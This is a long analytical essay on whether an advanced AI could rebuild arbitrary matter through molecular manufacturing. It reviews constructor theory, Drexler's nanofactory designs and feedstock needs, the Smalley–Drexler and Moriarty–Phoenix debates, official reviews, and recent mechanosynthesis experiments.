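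In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argued that any physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable, given the right knowledge. If some transformation stayed out of reach whatever people knew, he reasoned, this would be a regularity in nature, and its explanation would be a law of nature or follow from one. He called human beings universal constructors, able to turn anything into anything that the laws allow. This is the closest a physicist has come to the claim that an AI could use any atoms. An AI that knew more than people do would seem to fit Deutsch's description even better.

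### From possible to affordable

In constructor theory, a task can be impossible even if the laws of motion allow it. For example, those laws allow milk that has mixed into coffee to separate again, but *Counterfactuals in Macroscopic Quantum Physics* counts this kind of task as impossible because no device can do it reliably and repeatedly without some lasting change to its surroundings. Separating a mixture becomes possible once the task includes an input of energy and an output of waste heat, so a careful statement of what a machine can do with matter has to list the energy too.

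In every other respect, "possible" is a very weak word. Chemistry can't turn a human body into a steel beam of nearly the same mass, because the body has far too little iron. Yet no conservation law seems to forbid the transformation, because massive stars make iron out of lighter elements. If nothing else in physics forbids it, constructor theory classes it as possible, just like baking bread. *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026) calls constructor theory implementation-agnostic, which is a virtue in a theory of fundamental laws. But what is practical for a given agent depends almost entirely on implementation: the machinery it already has, the time and energy it would need to build the rest, and what other uses the machinery has.

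A defender of Deutsch could reply that his book allows the transformation to come with conditions, such as a fixed time and a fixed stock of resources. "Turn this hillside into computers within a year, using these factories and this much electricity" is then a task like any other, either forbidden or achievable with the right knowledge. That seems correct, but the principle doesn't establish which, and with conditions this tight, the laws of thermodynamics and chemistry may well forbid the task. Anyone who claims that an AI could do it has to do the calculations. Allowing unlimited time and resources makes it easier to believe that the task is achievable, but doesn't show what an AI could do this century.

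It is also unclear how much content the principle has. If "the right knowledge" means whatever knowledge would be enough, people can always blame a failure on knowledge they don't yet have. *Ruliology* (2023), a commentary from outside the constructor theory programme, makes a related complaint about a different claim of Deutsch's, that realizing something requires matter. It calls this a tautology, since by "realization" he means realization in a material system. It also finds an element of purpose in the theory, since its constructors have an end product in view.

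The programme's papers defend it in general terms, though they don't reply to that commentary. *Constructor Theory of Probability* (2015) states that the principles are proposed laws of physics, not just a new way of writing down existing theories. *Constructor Theory of Information* compares them with conservation laws, which experiments can refute along with the theories that obey them, as happened to the supposed law that nature treats left and right alike. This defence is fair for principles that rule something out, but weaker for the claim that something is "achievable, given the right knowledge", because no finite run of failures could refute that claim. The formal theory of the universal constructor is also unfinished. In June 2026, the reference list of *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) still gave Deutsch's paper on the subject as "in preparation".

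Constructor theory is therefore mostly useful for framing the claim about atoms. If some rearrangement of matter can never be achieved, there must be a law that explains why, and a sceptic can reasonably be asked to name it. But the sceptics in this dispute usually argue only that the process would be too slow or too wasteful, or that nobody has shown a way to start it, and these objections are all compatible with Deutsch's principle.

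Von Neumann's result gives firmer support, but to a different premise. It removes the objection that machines can only build simpler machines, so that an automated industry would have to run down without people. This applies to ordinary industry as much as to molecular manufacturing. Von Neumann remarked that one could in principle set up a machine shop able to copy any machine, given enough time and raw materials. Designs at the molecular scale still need those raw materials. An assembler that the company Zyvex outlined in the late 1990s, reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, would have used tiny robotic arms to snap molecular building blocks together, with power and instructions coming from outside. Its designers required it to be able to handle the materials it was made of, which they called closure, but the blocks still had to be delivered to it.

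## How molecular manufacturing is meant to work and what it must be fed

Zyvex's assembler would have needed a supply of ready-made molecular blocks, and the more detailed designs for molecular manufacturing have much the same requirement. Their machines would build by steering particular molecules through particular reactions, so they would need a supply of those molecules in fairly pure form. The designs therefore need much more specific raw material than the phrase "any atoms" suggests.

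### From proteins to stiffer machines

The technical proposal is older than *Engines of Creation*. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, pointed out that living cells contain counterparts of most machine parts. Microtubules act as struts and collagen as cable, and some bacteria swim with a reversible rotary motor. He also proposed the route he later described in the book, from newly designed proteins to arms that handle single molecules.

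Chemists at the time could not predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler replied that engineers don't need to understand every protein, only to find some that fold predictably. A protein of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, designers would have far more than they could ever use. This part of the forecast has held up well. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, reported that designing and making a new protein took weeks.

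Protein machines would have limited uses because they need water and moderate temperatures. Drexler therefore wanted to use them to build a second generation of machines from compact solids with strong bonds in all three dimensions. These machines could work without water, at low pressure, and handle molecules too reactive to survive in a cell. *Nanosystems* (Drexler, 1992) is mainly about this second generation. Drexler favoured materials called diamondoid, which have a stiff framework like that of diamond but need not be pure carbon. *Design of Diamondoid Nanomachines*, a Foresight Institute talk abstract, says these materials were chosen for their predictability, stability and good control of position despite thermal vibration.

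### One reaction at a time

In ordinary chemical synthesis, molecules in solution collide at random, and heat gives some collisions enough energy to cause a reaction. A chemist who wants to change one bond in a large molecule must find a way to leave similar bonds alone. In mechanosynthesis, a mechanical device would select the bond by its position.

In rough outline, adding carbon to a diamond surface would start with removing one of the hydrogen atoms that cap the surface and keep it from reacting. A tool whose tip binds hydrogen more strongly than the surface does pulls the atom off, leaving a carbon atom with a free bond. The arm then uses another tool to press a small reactive group, such as a pair of carbon atoms, against the exposed site. The push can supply energy that would come from heat in a flask. Once a new bond has formed, the arm pulls back, and the bond between the group and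 the tool breaks if it is the weaker one. The carbon stays on the workpiece, and the machinery reloads the empty tool.

In a 1991 description that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints, Drexler compared each tool to a single-shot stapler that comes loaded with a few atoms. A stapler takes only one kind of staple, and a tool shaped for acetylene, a gas with two carbon and two hydrogen atoms per molecule, similarly could not use a splinter of wood. The tools' reactive tips would also bond to stray molecules, so the designs keep the workspace sealed and chemically inert.

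### Stiffness and errors

Heat keeps the atoms of the arm moving, so its tip wobbles around the target. If the arm behaves like a spring of stiffness K, the average squared displacement of the tip in any one direction is

⟨x²⟩ = kT / K,

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. For a tip with a stiffness of 25 newtons per metre, the formula gives a typical displacement (the square root of the average) of 0.013 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.154 nanometres apart, so the typical wobble is about a twelfth of that distance.

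The error rate depends on how often the tip wobbles much further than usual, and this depends very strongly on stiffness. In the same model, a tip with a stiffness of 25 newtons per metre has a chance of about 1 in 10¹⁴ of being more than 0.1 nanometres off target in a given direction. At half that stiffness, the chance is about 1 in 25 million. This is why Drexler designed his arm to be short and thick, and why floppy proteins could only be a starting point. Cooling would also help, since the mean squared displacement falls in proportion to the temperature.

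*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives an expected error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per operation for mature systems. A diamond cube one thousandth of a millimetre wide contains about 180 billion atoms. If each atom took one operation, only about one cube in 6,000 would contain an error. Drexler's popular 1991 account gave a rate of one in a trillion, at which about one cube in six would contain an error. The simplest assembler in *Nanosystems* has about 20 million atoms and 100 moving parts, and it could tolerate a rate as high as 10⁻⁸. At that rate, and with one operation per atom, about four copies in five would have no errors.

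In 1981 Drexler also relied on inspection to limit errors. If a machine checks its work, the final error rate is roughly the rate at which it makes mistakes multiplied by the fraction the check misses. He noted that some cells copy DNA with about one error per 10¹¹ units, which is lower than the failure rates that engineers routinely design around. Checking still couldn't make a large object perfect, because background radiation would damage a cubic metre of flawless diamond before any machine could finish it.

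These calculations cover vibration and assume the planned reaction happens whenever the tip is on target. Vibration is the easier half of the problem, because physicists understand well how heat makes a spring vibrate. Most of the dispute about feasibility is about the reactions.

### The example factory

Drexler argues that small machines can place atoms very fast, although a single arm would still be hopelessly slow at building anything large. An arm a million times smaller than a factory robot has a million times less distance to cover, so at the same speed it can repeat its motion a million times as often. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) puts the arm in Drexler's book at 4 million atoms. If it placed one atom per operation at a million operations a second, it would handle its own mass in four seconds.

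The book opens with a list of devices and capabilities that Drexler considered physically possible and practically achievable. The table gives the most relevant figures, as Rintamaki quotes them.

| Capability | Claimed figure |
|---|---|
| Positioning of reactive molecules | to about 0.1 nanometres |
| Operations per device | over 1 million a second |
| Assembly of 1 kg of products | under 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) |
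| Doubling of the production system itself | under 10,000 seconds |
| Cooling of a cubic centimetre of machinery | about 100 kilowatts |
| Volume of a logic gate | about 10 cubic nanometres |
| Computing | 10¹⁶ instructions a second per watt |

The example system near the end of the book would meet the target for assembly. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the system weighs about 1 kilogram and makes a 1-kilogram product, about 20 centimetres across, in about an hour. Small organic molecules enter in solution, and a sorting mechanism picks them out and orients them. They then pass through ten stages, in which progressively larger and slower machines assemble progressively larger parts.

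Most of the early stages use mills, in which tools on moving belts meet workpieces and repeat the same reaction. Mills are fast and efficient but inflexible. Programmable arms take over once the blocks are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and most of the variety in the products comes from how the arms put those blocks together. If the factory could make all its own components, it could copy itself in about an hour.

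The energy requirement looks high but not absurd. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* assumes that an early assembler wastes as much energy in making each bond as the bond contains, or 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per carbon atom. A kilogram of diamond would then take about 56 megajoules, or 15 kilowatt-hours, roughly the electricity that a smelter uses to make a kilogram of aluminium. A factory producing a kilogram an hour would draw about 15 kilowatts and have to get rid of most of it as heat. In a cube 20 centimetres wide, that is about 2 watts per cubic centimetre, far below the cooling capacity claimed in the table. A mature design should waste less.

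All these numbers are calculated for machines that nobody has built. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a later proposal in the same tradition, says that earlier ones, including Drexler's, gave too little detail to estimate how difficult or useful they would be. The figure of one hour per kilogram is therefore best read as an estimate of what fast, tiny parts would allow if they worked. It is much weaker evidence of what a first factory would do.

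### What goes in

According to *Nanofactory*, the main input to a diamondoid nanofactory is a simple hydrocarbon such as natural gas, propane or acetylene. The factory might also need small amounts of other simple molecules to supply oxygen, nitrogen or silicon, and it would need electricity and cooling. In a study of the economics, Freitas (2006) imagined household nanofactories that receive acetylene or propane through a pipe, as homes now receive gas and water.

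Most designs for diamondoid machinery use only 12 elements: hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, fluorine, aluminium, silicon, phosphorus, sulphur, chlorine, boron and germanium. Carbon is the main structural element because it forms four strong bonds and can form a rigid three-dimensional framework. Nitrogen usually forms three bonds, oxygen two and hydrogen one, so they are useful for capping surfaces. Iron, copper and nearly all other metals are not on the list.

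One of the more detailed proposals depends on a specific raw material. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes an assembler, designed by Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, that floats in octane, a liquid hydrocarbon, with acetylene dissolved in it. The assembler takes in acetylene for the carbon and gets rid of the unwanted hydrogen by making more octane. Nine acetylene molecules contain 18 carbon and 18 hydrogen atoms. One octane molecule carries away all 18 hydrogens but also 8 of the carbons, so if the product is pure diamond, only 10 of the 18 carbon atoms end up in it. Propane couldn't replace acetylene without a redesign, because it has more hydrogen per carbon atom than octane does, so making octane wouldn't remove all the hydrogen.

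The assembler also has to contain elements other than carbon and hydrogen. In the same proposal, a pair of silicon atoms grips each arriving acetylene molecule, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* mentions tin and germanium as possible alternatives. Carbon bonds more weakly to these elements than to other carbon atoms, which helps the tool release what it holds. Freitas and Merkle call imports of such extra elements "vitamins". The assembler needs no vitamins to make products of pure carbon and hydrogen, but it would need them to make another assembler. The amounts are so tiny that supply is hardly a problem.

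Other proposals don't rely on a piped supply. Yudkowsky has described microscopic diamondoid machines that would run on sunlight and build themselves from the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. Air and water vapour contain all four elements, though gathering them in the open is much harder than unloading purified acetylene. Such a machine could operate in far more places than one that depends on a pipeline, but it couldn't use a wider range of elements.

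### What a few light elements could become

Many structural parts could be made from carbon and hydrogen alone. Diamond is the hardest common material, and carbon nanotubes are among the strongest fibres known. *Machine phase fullerene nanotechnology* (1998) shows gears designed from only those two elements, with nanotubes as the shafts and small carbon rings as the teeth. Beams, casings, bearings and gears could therefore all be made from the carbon and hydrogen in natural gas. Designers would still prefer a wider choice of elements, and the abstract from the Foresight Institute refers to reasons for using diamondoid materials with many atoms other than carbon.

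Present-day chips depend on the electrical properties of silicon, but the computers in *Nanosystems* are mechanical. Tiny rods slide past one another, and a knob on one rod either blocks another rod or lets it move, which is enough to build any logic circuit. Such a computer needs stiff rods and smooth channels but no semiconductor. Each gate would take about 0.1 nanoseconds to switch, slower than a modern transistor, but the gates would be so small and use so little energy that Drexler expected far more computing per watt. If he was right, an optimizer with this technology could build computers from carbon instead of silicon.

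Rintamaki quotes an energy use of less than 10⁻²¹ joules per switching operation. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release about three times that much heat, so the figure can apply only to operations that erase nothing, and programs would have to be written to account for this.

Motors could also do without most metals. Large electric motors usually have copper coils and iron cores, and many have magnets made with rare-earth elements. *Nanosystems* describes electrostatic motors, which turn because electric charges attract and repel. These need conductors and insulators, and carbon can in principle provide both, since graphite conducts electricity and diamond does not. A large machine would get its power from vast numbers of these small motors.

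Some products, however, depend on the nucleus of a particular element or on the way its electrons behave. No arrangement of carbon atoms is a nuclear fuel like uranium. Strong permanent magnets need metals such as iron or neodymium, and a lithium battery needs lithium. Drexler and his co-authors took this for granted in their popular writing. The Foresight Institute's *Working with Nanotechnology* describes a fictional workshop of the future whose machines can build almost anything, but whose owner still stocks rare materials, including a container of "prepared platinum" beside the carbon feedstock. An optimizer might avoid many such needs by choosing a different design, as the rod computer avoids silicon, but it would have to find a substitute for each purpose separately.

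### Versatile elements and ordinary rock

As its advocates describe it, molecular manufacturing makes a few light elements extremely versatile, but it does not make all matter equivalent. Of the four grades of fungibility, it is closest to grade 3 (separate and rebuild). The example factory would rebuild with a dozen or so elements, but most of the separating would have to be done beforehand. The factory sorts molecules that arrive in a clean solution, which is much easier than separating elements from rock and soil.

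Ordinary industry could turn some materials into feedstock for a nanofactory. Chemical plants have long made acetylene from coal and limestone, and they can turn wood into gas and the gas into simple hydrocarbons. The optimizer could therefore feed a forest to a nanofactory through a series of chemical plants, most of which already exist in some form, without needing a universal machine for taking things apart.

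Rock is harder to judge. About 82 percent of the mass of the Earth's crust is oxygen, silicon and aluminium. All three are on the list of 12, but mostly as minor ingredients, and carbon makes up well under 1 percent of the crust. To use rock in bulk, an optimizer would need designs based on materials such as quartz, sapphire or silicon carbide, along with tools and reactions for each. *Nanosystems* examines several ways of building diamond in detail and turns to non-diamondoid structures only at the end of that discussion. Nothing in chemistry obviously rules out such structures. But Drexler didn't design a factory that runs on rock, so people who cite his numbers to argue that an AI could use a mountain are applying them to a different design.

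Human bodies are a better source of material for these designs than mountains, because they consist mostly of the light elements the designs use. But an adult contains only about as much carbon as 16 kilograms of propane, which comes ready to use.

### How far Drexler says it goes

Drexler's claims about what molecular manufacturing could build have grown more cautious since the 1980s, though even then they were more qualified than his reputation suggests. In 1981 he wrote that "one may speculate" that his methods could make most structures of technological interest. In 1986, according to Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, he made his best-known claim, that assemblers would be able to bond atoms together in "virtually any stable pattern". But his 1986 book also said that assemblers would not be able to build everything that could exist. One of his examples was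 a structure that would be stable when complete but would fall apart when almost complete, like a stone arch built without scaffolding.

By 2006 Drexler was saying that tiny self-replicating machines were needlessly complex and inefficient, and that desktop factories fed with simple chemicals would work better. He compared such a factory to a computer, which can replace a typewriter, a calculator and a record player because all three tasks come down to arranging bits. A nanofactory would arrange the "elementary building blocks of matter" in the same way. The analogy explains the variety of products but is misleading about inputs, because bits are interchangeable, while a carbon atom can't replace a platinum one. Drexler's own cost estimate shows the dependence on inputs, since he expected raw materials to be the main expense, at about a dollar a kilogram, then a typical price for industrial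 feedstocks.

In his 2013 book, *Radical Abundance*, Drexler promised that atomically precise manufacturing would transform civilization. Rintamaki notes that the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* headed its review "Delusions of Grandeur". But large claims about what the technology could make are compatible with modest claims about the ingredients it could use, and Drexler made the modest claims explicit two years later. He told Open Philanthropy that the concept does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object, and he called the idea of literally building "atom by atom" a technically inaccurate popularization.

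Drexler's (2015) keynote at a US Department of Energy workshop, *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, presented positioning devices as platforms for an expanding range of chemistries and components. On this view, the technology would become more general in stages, as engineers developed new reactions and building blocks. An AI might get through those stages much faster than human chemists could, but each new reaction or block would still require its own ingredients.

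## The dispute over whether assemblers are feasible

The figures for Drexler's factory assume that each tool causes only the intended reaction. Chemists and physicists have argued about that assumption for decades, mostly with very few experiments to draw on. Since December 2025, however, a Canadian company has reported several kinds of reaction carried out by mechanical motion alone. Its results are relevant to most of the old objections, though not always in Drexler's favour.

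### Smalley's fingers

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He campaigned for a national nanotechnology research programme and said that reading *Engines of Creation* had started him on the subject. But in *Scientific American* in 2001 he argued that assemblers could not work, because their fingers would be too fat and too sticky. A reaction involves several atoms at once. The fingers that controlled them would be made of atoms too, so they wouldn't all fit around the site. And an atom that bonds to a finger firmly enough to travel with it may not come off in the right place.

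*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents four letters in which the two men debate whether assemblers are feasible. Drexler wrote that Smalley had attacked a design nobody had proposed. The tools Drexler had in mind would move whole reactive molecules into place, and because the atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, each atom wouldn't need its own finger. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers.

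Smalley welcomed the agreement about fingers and turned to the enzymes. He asked where an assembler would get them and how it would replace damaged ones. He wrote that enzymes work in water and so can't make silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium. If Drexler meant an equally selective chemistry that works without water, Smalley wrote, it had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. He said conveyors and arms would bring molecules together, as solvents and random motion do in a flask, and that keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions.

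Smalley's last letter contains his best argument. An arm can control six variables, which describe the position and orientation of whatever it holds. A reacting group of ten atoms has thirty coordinates, three for each atom, and the reaction has to follow a particular path through that thirty-dimensional space. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would make them react, but he expected the wrong reaction most of the time. Drexler had already answered that bonds inside the molecules keep most of those coordinates close to their resting values, so the arm only has to reach a position from which the intended reaction is easy and the others are hard. If no such position exists, the designer must choose different reactants or make something else. Smalley said he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions was anything but "a very, very short list".

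The letters settled one point, which is that neither man believed fingers could pick up and place separate atoms. Drexler's designs don't require it. The argument about water was weak, since chipmakers grow silicon crystals without it, and chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in almost dry solvents. Drexler's claim that *Nanosystems* had withstood a decade of scrutiny was not much stronger, because hardly anyone had tested its reactions in a laboratory. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) reported that none of the experts its researchers spoke to had called the exchange conclusive.

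The dispute did not settle how many reactions belong on Smalley's list, and the number matters a good deal for the claim that an AI could use any atoms. A factory with five reliable reactions might be very productive, but it would make only a few kinds of product from a few kinds of input. Drexler's advice to choose another target is a concession that some stable structures may be out of reach.

### Heat, friction and surfaces that rearrange

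Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, thought that Drexler's approach broke no physical law but was the least likely of the available routes to succeed. He explained why in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004). His first set of reasons concerns small machines in a fluid, where viscosity matters far more than inertia. Physicists measure the balance between the two with the Reynolds number,

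Re = ρvL / μ,

where ρ is the density of the fluid, v the speed of the object, L its length and μ the viscosity. For a submarine 100 metres long moving at 10 metres a second, Re is about a billion. For a device a thousandth of a millimetre long that covers ten times its own length each second, it is about one hundred-thousandth, and the device stops almost as soon as its motor does. Molecules of the fluid also bombard it constantly, so that its parts flex and it never holds still. And surfaces attract each other so strongly at this scale that it would probably stick to the first one it met.

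These points count mainly against miniature submarines in the bloodstream. Drexler's factory would avoid the fluid by working in a sealed vacuum, but a vacuum does not remove Jones's other worries. Heat shakes solid parts there too, which makes close tolerances hard to keep, and he expected it would be hard to keep sliding surfaces from sticking or producing excessive friction. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022), a sympathetic account, accepts much of this. Oil molecules are too big to lubricate parts of this size, atoms make every surface lumpy, and even diamond is rubbery in struts a few atoms thick. The article suggests slippery materials such as graphene or carbon nanotubes. These may be adequate for bearings, but they don't help at the tip of a tool, which has to be reactive to do its job.

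Surfaces also rearrange themselves. An atom at the surface of a solid has unused bonds and may shift to bond with a neighbour, so the surface may differ from the design. A layer of hydrogen prevents this on a finished piece of diamond, but a part under construction has to be bare wherever the next atom goes.

Jones wanted engineers to copy living cells, which are made of soft materials and exploit random motion instead of resisting it. He argued that evolution had already optimized life for the physics of the nanoscale. If he was right, the technology that eventually works will look more like an engineered bacterium than a desktop factory, and the materials it can use and the things it can make will be closer to those of living things.

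### Moriarty, Phoenix and the attempt on diamond

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, moves atoms and molecules with microscope probes. In 2004 he began a long exchange with Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small organization that took Drexler's ideas seriously. Moriarty picked one of the simplest proposed reactions, in which a tool places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, and judged it nearly impossible in practice. To prepare the tool, the operator would first have to strip hydrogen from it with a second tool, and Moriarty asked how the operator would locate one tool with the other. In his own laboratory, making a good probe tip took a great deal of time and patience. Even then, many experiments failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the tip, which is roughly what Smalley had predicted.

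Advocates replied that a factory would need only a handful of reliable reactions, repeated many times, but it was not clear that they had even one. In 2004 Freitas, Merkle and their colleagues published calculations for the tool Moriarty was discussing, a small diamond-like cage in which two germanium atoms hold the carbon pair. Lowering the tool onto diamond released about 3 electronvolts of energy, so the pair would bond to the surface readily. Pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts, and the carbon was more likely to come away with it than stay behind. The germanium tool failed in four out of five simulations, and a silicon version failed every time. In a later, more elaborate simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time. The calculations also showed that two tools would fuse if their tips met, and that a tool could ruin itself by pulling hydrogen off its neighbour.

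The simulations disagreed too much to replace an experiment, and Moriarty agreed to try one. His group started work on diamond in 2008 but had only a few blurred images after ten months. A damaged tip is easy to restore on silicon, because the operator can press it gently into the surface until it picks up a fresh silicon end. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces were also much harder to prepare than silicon ones. The group switched to silicon and used the tip to flip a tiny mechanical switch, but it never tested the carbon reaction on diamond.

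The diamond work stopped because the surface was difficult to see, a problem that Smalley and Drexler had not discussed. This is only weak evidence about whether the reaction itself would work.

### What the official reviews found

At the request of the US Congress, the National Research Council considered the question in 2006 as part of a review of the government's nanotechnology programme. According to GiveWell, the Council devoted four pages to the question and identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations. But it did not accept them as a guide to what factories could do. It found that the range of possible reactions, the error rates, the speed and the energy efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It also said that Drexler's work was hard to evaluate because it fell outside the mainstream of both science, which looks for new knowledge, and engineering, which designs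 things that people can build more or less immediately. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive in 2004, saying it had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. But it discussed the subject on only two pages and relied on the letters between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Drexler and Phoenix, and one chemist's opinion. The American finding, in effect that assemblers have not been proven feasible, deserves more weight.

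The specialists GiveWell interviewed in 2015 generally thought some form of the technology was plausible in principle. Moriarty expected it to work with only a limited range of materials. Jones doubted that soft, protein-like machines could ever build hard ones.

### Moving atoms, from 1989

Most of the relevant experiments use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp tip about a nanometre from a surface and measures the current that flows across the gap. In 1989 researchers at IBM used one to drag 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface to spell "IBM". Xenon hardly bonds to anything, so the experiment positioned atoms but involved almost no chemistry.

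Experimenters gradually learned to do chemistry with a microscope tip. In the 1990s they used electrons from the tip to knock single hydrogen atoms off silicon, which leaves reactive spots where other molecules can settle. Engineers have since used this method to make transistors that depend on a single atom. In 2000 a team used a tip to take two molecules through every step of a reaction. In 2003 another group used force alone to pull chosen silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back. In 2019 chemists used a tip to trim a larger molecule down to a ring of 18 carbon atoms.

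These experiments showed that people could make and break chosen bonds one at a time, but they were still far from assembly. Most of the products lay flat on a surface, and the xenon atoms and the swapped silicon atoms weren't parts of any machine. In most cases nobody knew exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip were arranged. A microscope can produce images without that knowledge, but if the tip is also a reactant, the operator is mixing a known chemical with an unknown one.

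### Turning the microscope upside down

Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) found a way round this in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. The team, which includes Freitas and Merkle, works for CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. Their probe has a flat silicon end, tens of nanometres across, which serves as the building site. The tools are molecules that stand on a second piece of silicon facing the probe. Each has a rigid cage containing one germanium atom, three legs that bond to the silicon, and a pair of carbon atoms on top, capped with an iodine atom. When the probe passes over one of these molecules, the molecule acts as the microscope tip and images the probe, so the operator knows the structure of both reactants.

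The operator first raises the voltage until the iodine comes off, leaving a carbon atom with a free bond. The operator then lines this atom up with the target, sets the voltage to zero and moves the two surfaces together. If nothing happens, the operator tries again 50 picometres closer (a picometre is a trillionth of a metre). The team began by pulling single hydrogen atoms off the probe. It calculated that a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts blocks this reaction at a distance but shrinks to nothing as the surfaces approach. The transfer then releases about 2 electronvolts, so it can happen even in extreme cold.

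Two more papers from the company followed. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) added pairs of carbon atoms to bare silicon and removed silicon atoms from it. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) covered the silicon with hydrogen, removed two hydrogen atoms from one spot, placed carbon there, and then built on it. The table gives the results.

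| Operation | Surface | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 27 of 28 |
| Add a carbon pair | Bare silicon | 107 of 197 |
| Remove a silicon atom, redesigned tool, 4 K | Bare silicon | 63 of 63 |
| Remove a silicon atom, redesigned tool, 77 K | Bare silicon | 100 of 100 |
| Add a carbon pair at a prepared spot | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 184 of 197 |
| Add a second pair next to the first | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 71 of 73 |
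| Lengthen one pair into a chain of four carbons | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 45 of 49 |
| Lengthen the other pair | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 27 of 32 |

The temperatures are in kelvins above absolute zero, so even the warmer experiment ran at about −196 °C.

Smalley had denied that a robot arm could do precise chemistry in a vacuum, but in these experiments one did some, without water or enzymes. His warning about wrong reactions was sound, however. On bare silicon, the original tool left its carbon behind only about half the time, and in many of the other trials it tore out a silicon atom instead. Blue and colleagues could plan only about five steps in a row before the results became too unpredictable. Two changes of the kind Drexler had recommended made the reactions more reliable. Replacing the tool's germanium atom with carbon and shortening its legs made it remove silicon every time.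 Changing the site raised the success rate for adding carbon to 93 percent.

The worry about surfaces that rearrange also proved justified. When the team removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the remaining atoms paired up in a new position on their own. In another case, the surface rearranged itself while the microscope was scanning it. Designers could make use of these shifts once someone had discovered and understood them.

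One reason for caution about these results is that all three papers are preprints from one company. The Canadian government and the company's parent, a banknote printer, funded at least part of the work. Another reason is that the microscope doesn't identify elements directly, so the teams inferred what they had made by comparing images with simulations and ruling out alternatives. The trial counts and repeated images are strong evidence, but confirmation by an independent laboratory would make the case stronger.

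### How far this is from a machine that builds machines

The largest carbon pattern in these papers is an X of nine pairs, or 18 atoms, while the simplest assembler in *Nanosystems* has about 20 million atoms. Later designers have used far fewer atoms for some parts. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* mentions a sketch of a manipulator arm with 2,596 atoms, which would narrow the gap in size if the arm worked.

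The gap in reliability is wider. Multiplying the four success rates from Cowie and colleagues gives a 70 percent chance of completing their sequence, which places eight carbon atoms. Of all 351 attempts, 93 percent succeeded. At that rate, a sequence of 100 steps would come out perfect about once in a thousand tries, and an arm of 2,596 atoms essentially never. The 7 percent error rate is about 7 million times what Drexler's simplest assembler could tolerate. Correcting errors along the way would help a great deal, and Blue and colleagues did remove stray silicon atoms with a further tool, but they needed another scan to find them. With several scans per operation, the work is vastly slower than the million operations a second in Drexler's plans.

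The apparatus also makes none of its own parts. Chemists produce the molecular tools in ordinary glassware, and each tool delivers its carbon once before the operator moves to a fresh one. A self-copying system would have to reload its tools or make new ones. It would also need arms, motors and a control system, and none of the experiments has built a moving part. The raw material is far from "any atoms", because the carbon arrives in a purpose-made molecule with an iodine cap.

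Still, the work has advanced quickly. In 2023 Moriarty said that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe. The four-carbon chains stand up from the surface, so they are at least a first step toward such a structure. But they are not diamond, and nobody has yet repeated the procedure on a diamond surface.

Drexler and Jones both told GiveWell in 2015 that they considered a softer route more promising. Drexler described a printer made of biological molecules that would work in solution and move its printing head in steps of about a nanometre. It would be too floppy to position small molecules, so it would be used to help build stiffer successors. Some of the required technology exists. Chemists can fold DNA into three-dimensional shapes, and a British team has made a molecular arm that picks up another molecule and puts it down elsewhere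 when someone changes the acidity of the solution, though the arm can make only one movement and carry only one kind of molecule.

### The argument from biology

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that people who doubt such machines are possible overlook the ones in their own bodies. Like Drexler in 1986, it cites the ribosome as a programmable molecular machine. Algae, which contain ribosomes, are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre across that can double in number in less than a day. Some programmable, self-copying molecular factories are therefore possible.

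The supplement then argues that much better ones are possible. The forces that hold most proteins in shape are tens or hundreds of times weaker than the bonds in diamond. According to the supplement, evolution relied on these weak forces because a small change to a loosely folded protein often yields another useful protein, while a small change to a tightly bonded structure usually doesn't. Evolution is also slow and can't plan. Even a mutation that raises reproductive success by 3 percent, a large advantage, takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Evolution will almost never find a device that needs five new parts and is useless until all five are present, but an engineer can design all five at once.

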